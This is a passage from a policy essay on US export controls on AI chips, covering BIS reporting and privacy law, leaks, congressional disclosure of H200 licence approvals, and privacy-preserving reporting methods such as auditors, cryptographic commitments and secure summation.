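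BIS's system mostly fits that ruling. A company in the United States that refuses to hand over its files can wait for a subpoena, which under the U.S. Code can be enforced only with a court order. But this protection does little for an exporter that needs a licence. BIS can refuse the application if the information is missing, so the company hands over its customer list without a judge reviewing the request.

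Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited the idea that people lose their privacy rights in records that someone else holds. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, almost 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Court held that they generally needed one because the records gave a detailed picture of his movements.

A chip's location reveals less about a person than the phone location records in the Carpenter ruling. A server stays in its rack, its owner is usually a company, and a timing check places it within about 32 kilometres at best. The 2024 cloud proposal was closer to Carpenter, since providers would have recorded the time and internet address of each log-in by foreign customers, some of them individuals. A Fourth Amendment challenge to the proposal would still have been uncertain, because Carpenter was narrow and lower courts have mostly declined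 to extend it to internet addresses. The Stored Communications Act was the more direct obstacle to the proposal.

These cases offer little protection to foreigners abroad. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. The Osaka operator and its Chinese-owned tenant are probably in a similar position, although the rule requires more information from them than from an American company renting out chips in the United States.

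### Leaks and break-ins

Legal secrecy does not stop hackers from copying the files. In October 2006 The Washington Post reported that hackers working through Chinese servers had attacked BIS. The bureau replaced hundreds of computers and said it had no evidence of lost data. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, whose department was tightening the chip controls. There seems to be no public record of a mass theft of licence files, but foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in them because they name Chinese buyers and describe what American officials know about those buyers.

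Another risk is that insiders will leak reports. A Treasury official, Natalie Edwards, gave a journalist many of the suspicious activity reports that banks file. BuzzFeed News and its partners published an investigation in 2020 based on more than 2,100 such reports, and a court later sentenced Edwards to six months in prison. The leak exposed people who had not been convicted of anything. It also showed the public that banks had kept moving money they considered suspicious, which official statistics had not shown.

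The November rule spreads similar information across many more places. A hacker who wants to know which Chinese firms rent chips in South-East Asia can now try a server distributor, whose defences are probably weaker than the Commerce Department's.

### What BIS and Congress disclose

BIS publishes totals and the names of companies that it penalises or puts on the Entity List. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that officials completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before a shipment and the rest afterwards. Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of all the checks. BIS also reported only 16 new licences for Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025.

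These numbers cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to chemicals, so they do not show how many checks involved AI chips or how many of those chips were missing.

Congress gets more information through a yearly report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), signed on 19 August 2025, requires this report to give the applicant, the product, the end user and its location, the estimated value, BIS's decision and the date of submission for each application it covers. It must also give the date, place and result of end-use checks. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Congress acted out of concern that BIS was approving too many exports of advanced technology to China. The first report was due in August 2026.

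The law is narrower than its title suggests, covering only recipients that are located in an arms-embargoed country and also appear on the Entity List or the military end-user list. The Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military does not count, so Tencent's place on it does not bring the 150,000 chips approved for that company into the report. The Trump administration blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba in November, but the report would leave out licence applications to supply it in Singapore, which is not an arms-embargoed country.

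Only the aggregate statistics in the report are exempt from the Act's secrecy clause. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* adds that Congress could already have requested everything in the report. BIS now has to send the information every year without being asked, which helps most when committee members don't know what to request.

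#### The November release

A committee can also publish what it receives, which is how the Chinese H200 approvals became public. The Act forbids committees and their members to disclose confidential submissions unless the full committee decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said its release was made under the chairman's authority in the Act. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, can demand the same files as the chairman but cannot publish them on his own.

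Brian Mast, the chairman, called the disclosure the most detailed in the Act's history, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Chris McGuire, a former US official, criticised the Commerce Department because the data showed that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list. The published figures support his figure. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips, or 31 per cent, a share that nobody outside the government could have calculated before the disclosure.

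The release also put the companies at a disadvantage. Alibaba's competitors learned how many chips it had wanted and how few of them BIS had approved, from which they could infer a lot about its plans and how far short of them it might fall. Public scrutiny of licences this large seems to justify that harm. BIS could have allowed much of the same scrutiny with less harm by publishing how many chips it had approved for companies on the Pentagon's list, without naming them.

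#### What researchers cannot learn

Researchers still do not know how many chips each buyer received. They also cannot find out:

- how many foreign data centres have applied to keep their Chinese customers before the February 2027 deadline
- how often sellers find red flags, and how many of those turn out to be harmless
- how often inspectors look for AI chips and find them missing

These gaps make it hard to judge whether the controls work. If BIS published the results of its chip inspections, analysts could estimate smuggling from the share of missing chips instead of from indictments and press reports, though they would have to adjust for officials choosing to inspect suspicious sites. The public also has no good way to tell whether a new reporting duty helps catch smugglers.

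### Rules without a prior comment period

The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and respond to comments before the rule takes effect. The President must notify the two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment and explain its purpose, so some members of Congress learn about a rule before the companies it affects do.

BIS often takes comments after a rule is in force. For the November rule, a company with trade secrets to protect submits a confidential version of its comment and a public one, and marks each in the file name. A file with neither mark becomes public. This procedure sensibly allows public debate while protecting trade secrets, but it starts after companies have begun to comply.

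The exemption also meant that BIS did not have to study how its January 2026 rule on H200 sales would affect small businesses. Agencies normally have to do this for a proposed rule, but BIS had no duty to publish a proposal first. It did have to estimate the paperwork, but its total of 28.3 hours a year does not match its own figures. In the same document, BIS estimates that the standard application form takes 29.7 minutes and expects 100 extra applications, which comes to 49.5 hours. A comment period would have let companies point this out before the rule took effect.

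The two reporting proposals of 2024 show how earlier publication can expose problems before a rule takes effect. BIS issued both under other laws and took comments first, and outside lawyers identified the conflict with the Stored Communications Act before any cloud company faced it. The risk of stockpiling, BIS's usual argument for speed, is a weaker reason to rush out a new form than a new licence requirement, because advance notice of a form can at worst let some sales go unreported. BIS could make the licence requirement binding immediately and publish the paperwork as a proposal.

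### Reports that reveal less

Designers of a reporting system can often limit what the government receives to the facts it needs. Chip controls already use some methods for doing this.

*Aggregate reports* have the longest history. The half-yearly Wassenaar reports, which name no customers, date from 1998. Such totals can show that Malaysia's imports have tripled but not which warehouse the chips left, so they would suit public reporting better than enforcement. BIS could publish quarterly counts of the AI chips approved for each country, combining countries with only one or two buyers so that the totals don't identify a company.

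*Thresholds* keep small users out of the system. The November rule sets a licence threshold of 12 million TPP but no minimum for the duty to check customers' ownership. BIS could exempt customers that rent fewer than 50 H200s from these checks. This would open a small gap, since it would take 16 front companies just below that limit to reach the licence threshold at one data centre, and a supplier could still look into groups of similar customers.

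Deletion dates are largely missing. The export rules require companies to keep records for at least five years but do not require them to destroy anything afterwards. The FBI must destroy identifying details of approved gun buyers within 24 hours, which shows that deletion can work in a sensitive field. BIS needs its records for longer because chips change hands and investigations start late, but that is a stronger reason to keep a buyer's identity than the name of an engineer who changed jobs in 2024.

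*Third-party auditors* can read the sensitive file and report only the conclusion. The January rule uses independent laboratories in a similar way for hardware, and the same approach would work for customer lists. An auditor could visit the Osaka site, see that companies from restricted countries rent 700 H200s, and certify that the total is under 12 million TPP without showing the chip seller any tenant's name. BIS would have to say that it accepts such certificates. It would also need to choose or approve the auditors, because a firm that depends on the data centre for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

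#### Proofs that hide the data

Cryptography can sometimes replace the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose the Osaka operator has three tenants from restricted countries, with 300, 250 and 150 H200s, and has to show that they have no more than 757 between them:

1. The operator turns each number into a sealed code, called a commitment. Nobody can read the number from the code, and the operator cannot change it later.
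2. Anyone can combine the three codes into one code for the total, without opening them.
3. The operator supplies a proof that the number inside the combined code is between 0 and 757. BIS checks the proof and learns nothing else about the number.

A common kind of commitment works as follows, where x is the number to hide, r is a random number that disguises it, and g and h are public values:

C(x, r) = gˣ × hʳ

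Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, because gˣ × gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ. So C(300, r₁) × C(250, r₂) × C(150, r₃) is a commitment to 700.

The technology is mature, and the cryptocurrency Monero has used compact proofs of this kind since 2018 to show that payments add up while hiding the amounts. No chip export rule appears to use them. Their main weakness is that they only confirm arithmetic. If the operator leaves out a tenant or records a Chinese-owned firm as Japanese, the proof will still pass. The inputs have to be verified separately, either by an auditor or by a meter in the chips that signs its readings.

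A related method could address the gap that a Chinese firm exploits by renting from several unconnected operators. Each pair of operators agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose three operators rent H200s to the same Shanghai retailer:

| Operator | H200s rented to the retailer | Secret numbers | Figure sent to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | +1,234 and +871 | 2,805 |
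| B | 600 | −1,234 and +2,500 | 1,866 |
| C | 500 | −871 and −2,500 | −2,871 |
| Total | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so BIS learns that the retailer rents 1,800 chips, or about 28 million TPP, but not how many it rents from each operator. Operators that don't serve the retailer would enter zero, so taking part would not reveal which operators do. Employers in Boston have used this kind of calculation to measure pay gaps between men and women without showing anyone their payrolls.

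The method would be harder to apply to chip rentals than to payrolls, because companies renting chips can hide behind several names. Operators would first have to recognise, for example, that three differently named customers belong to the same Shanghai parent, which requires the ownership checks that already worry them. They would still not have to send BIS a full register of who rents what.

BIS has a legal reason to look at such designs, because the 2018 Act requires it to review its reporting rules periodically in light of developments in information technology. The stated aim is to reduce costs, and the Act contains no equivalent instruction to collect less information.
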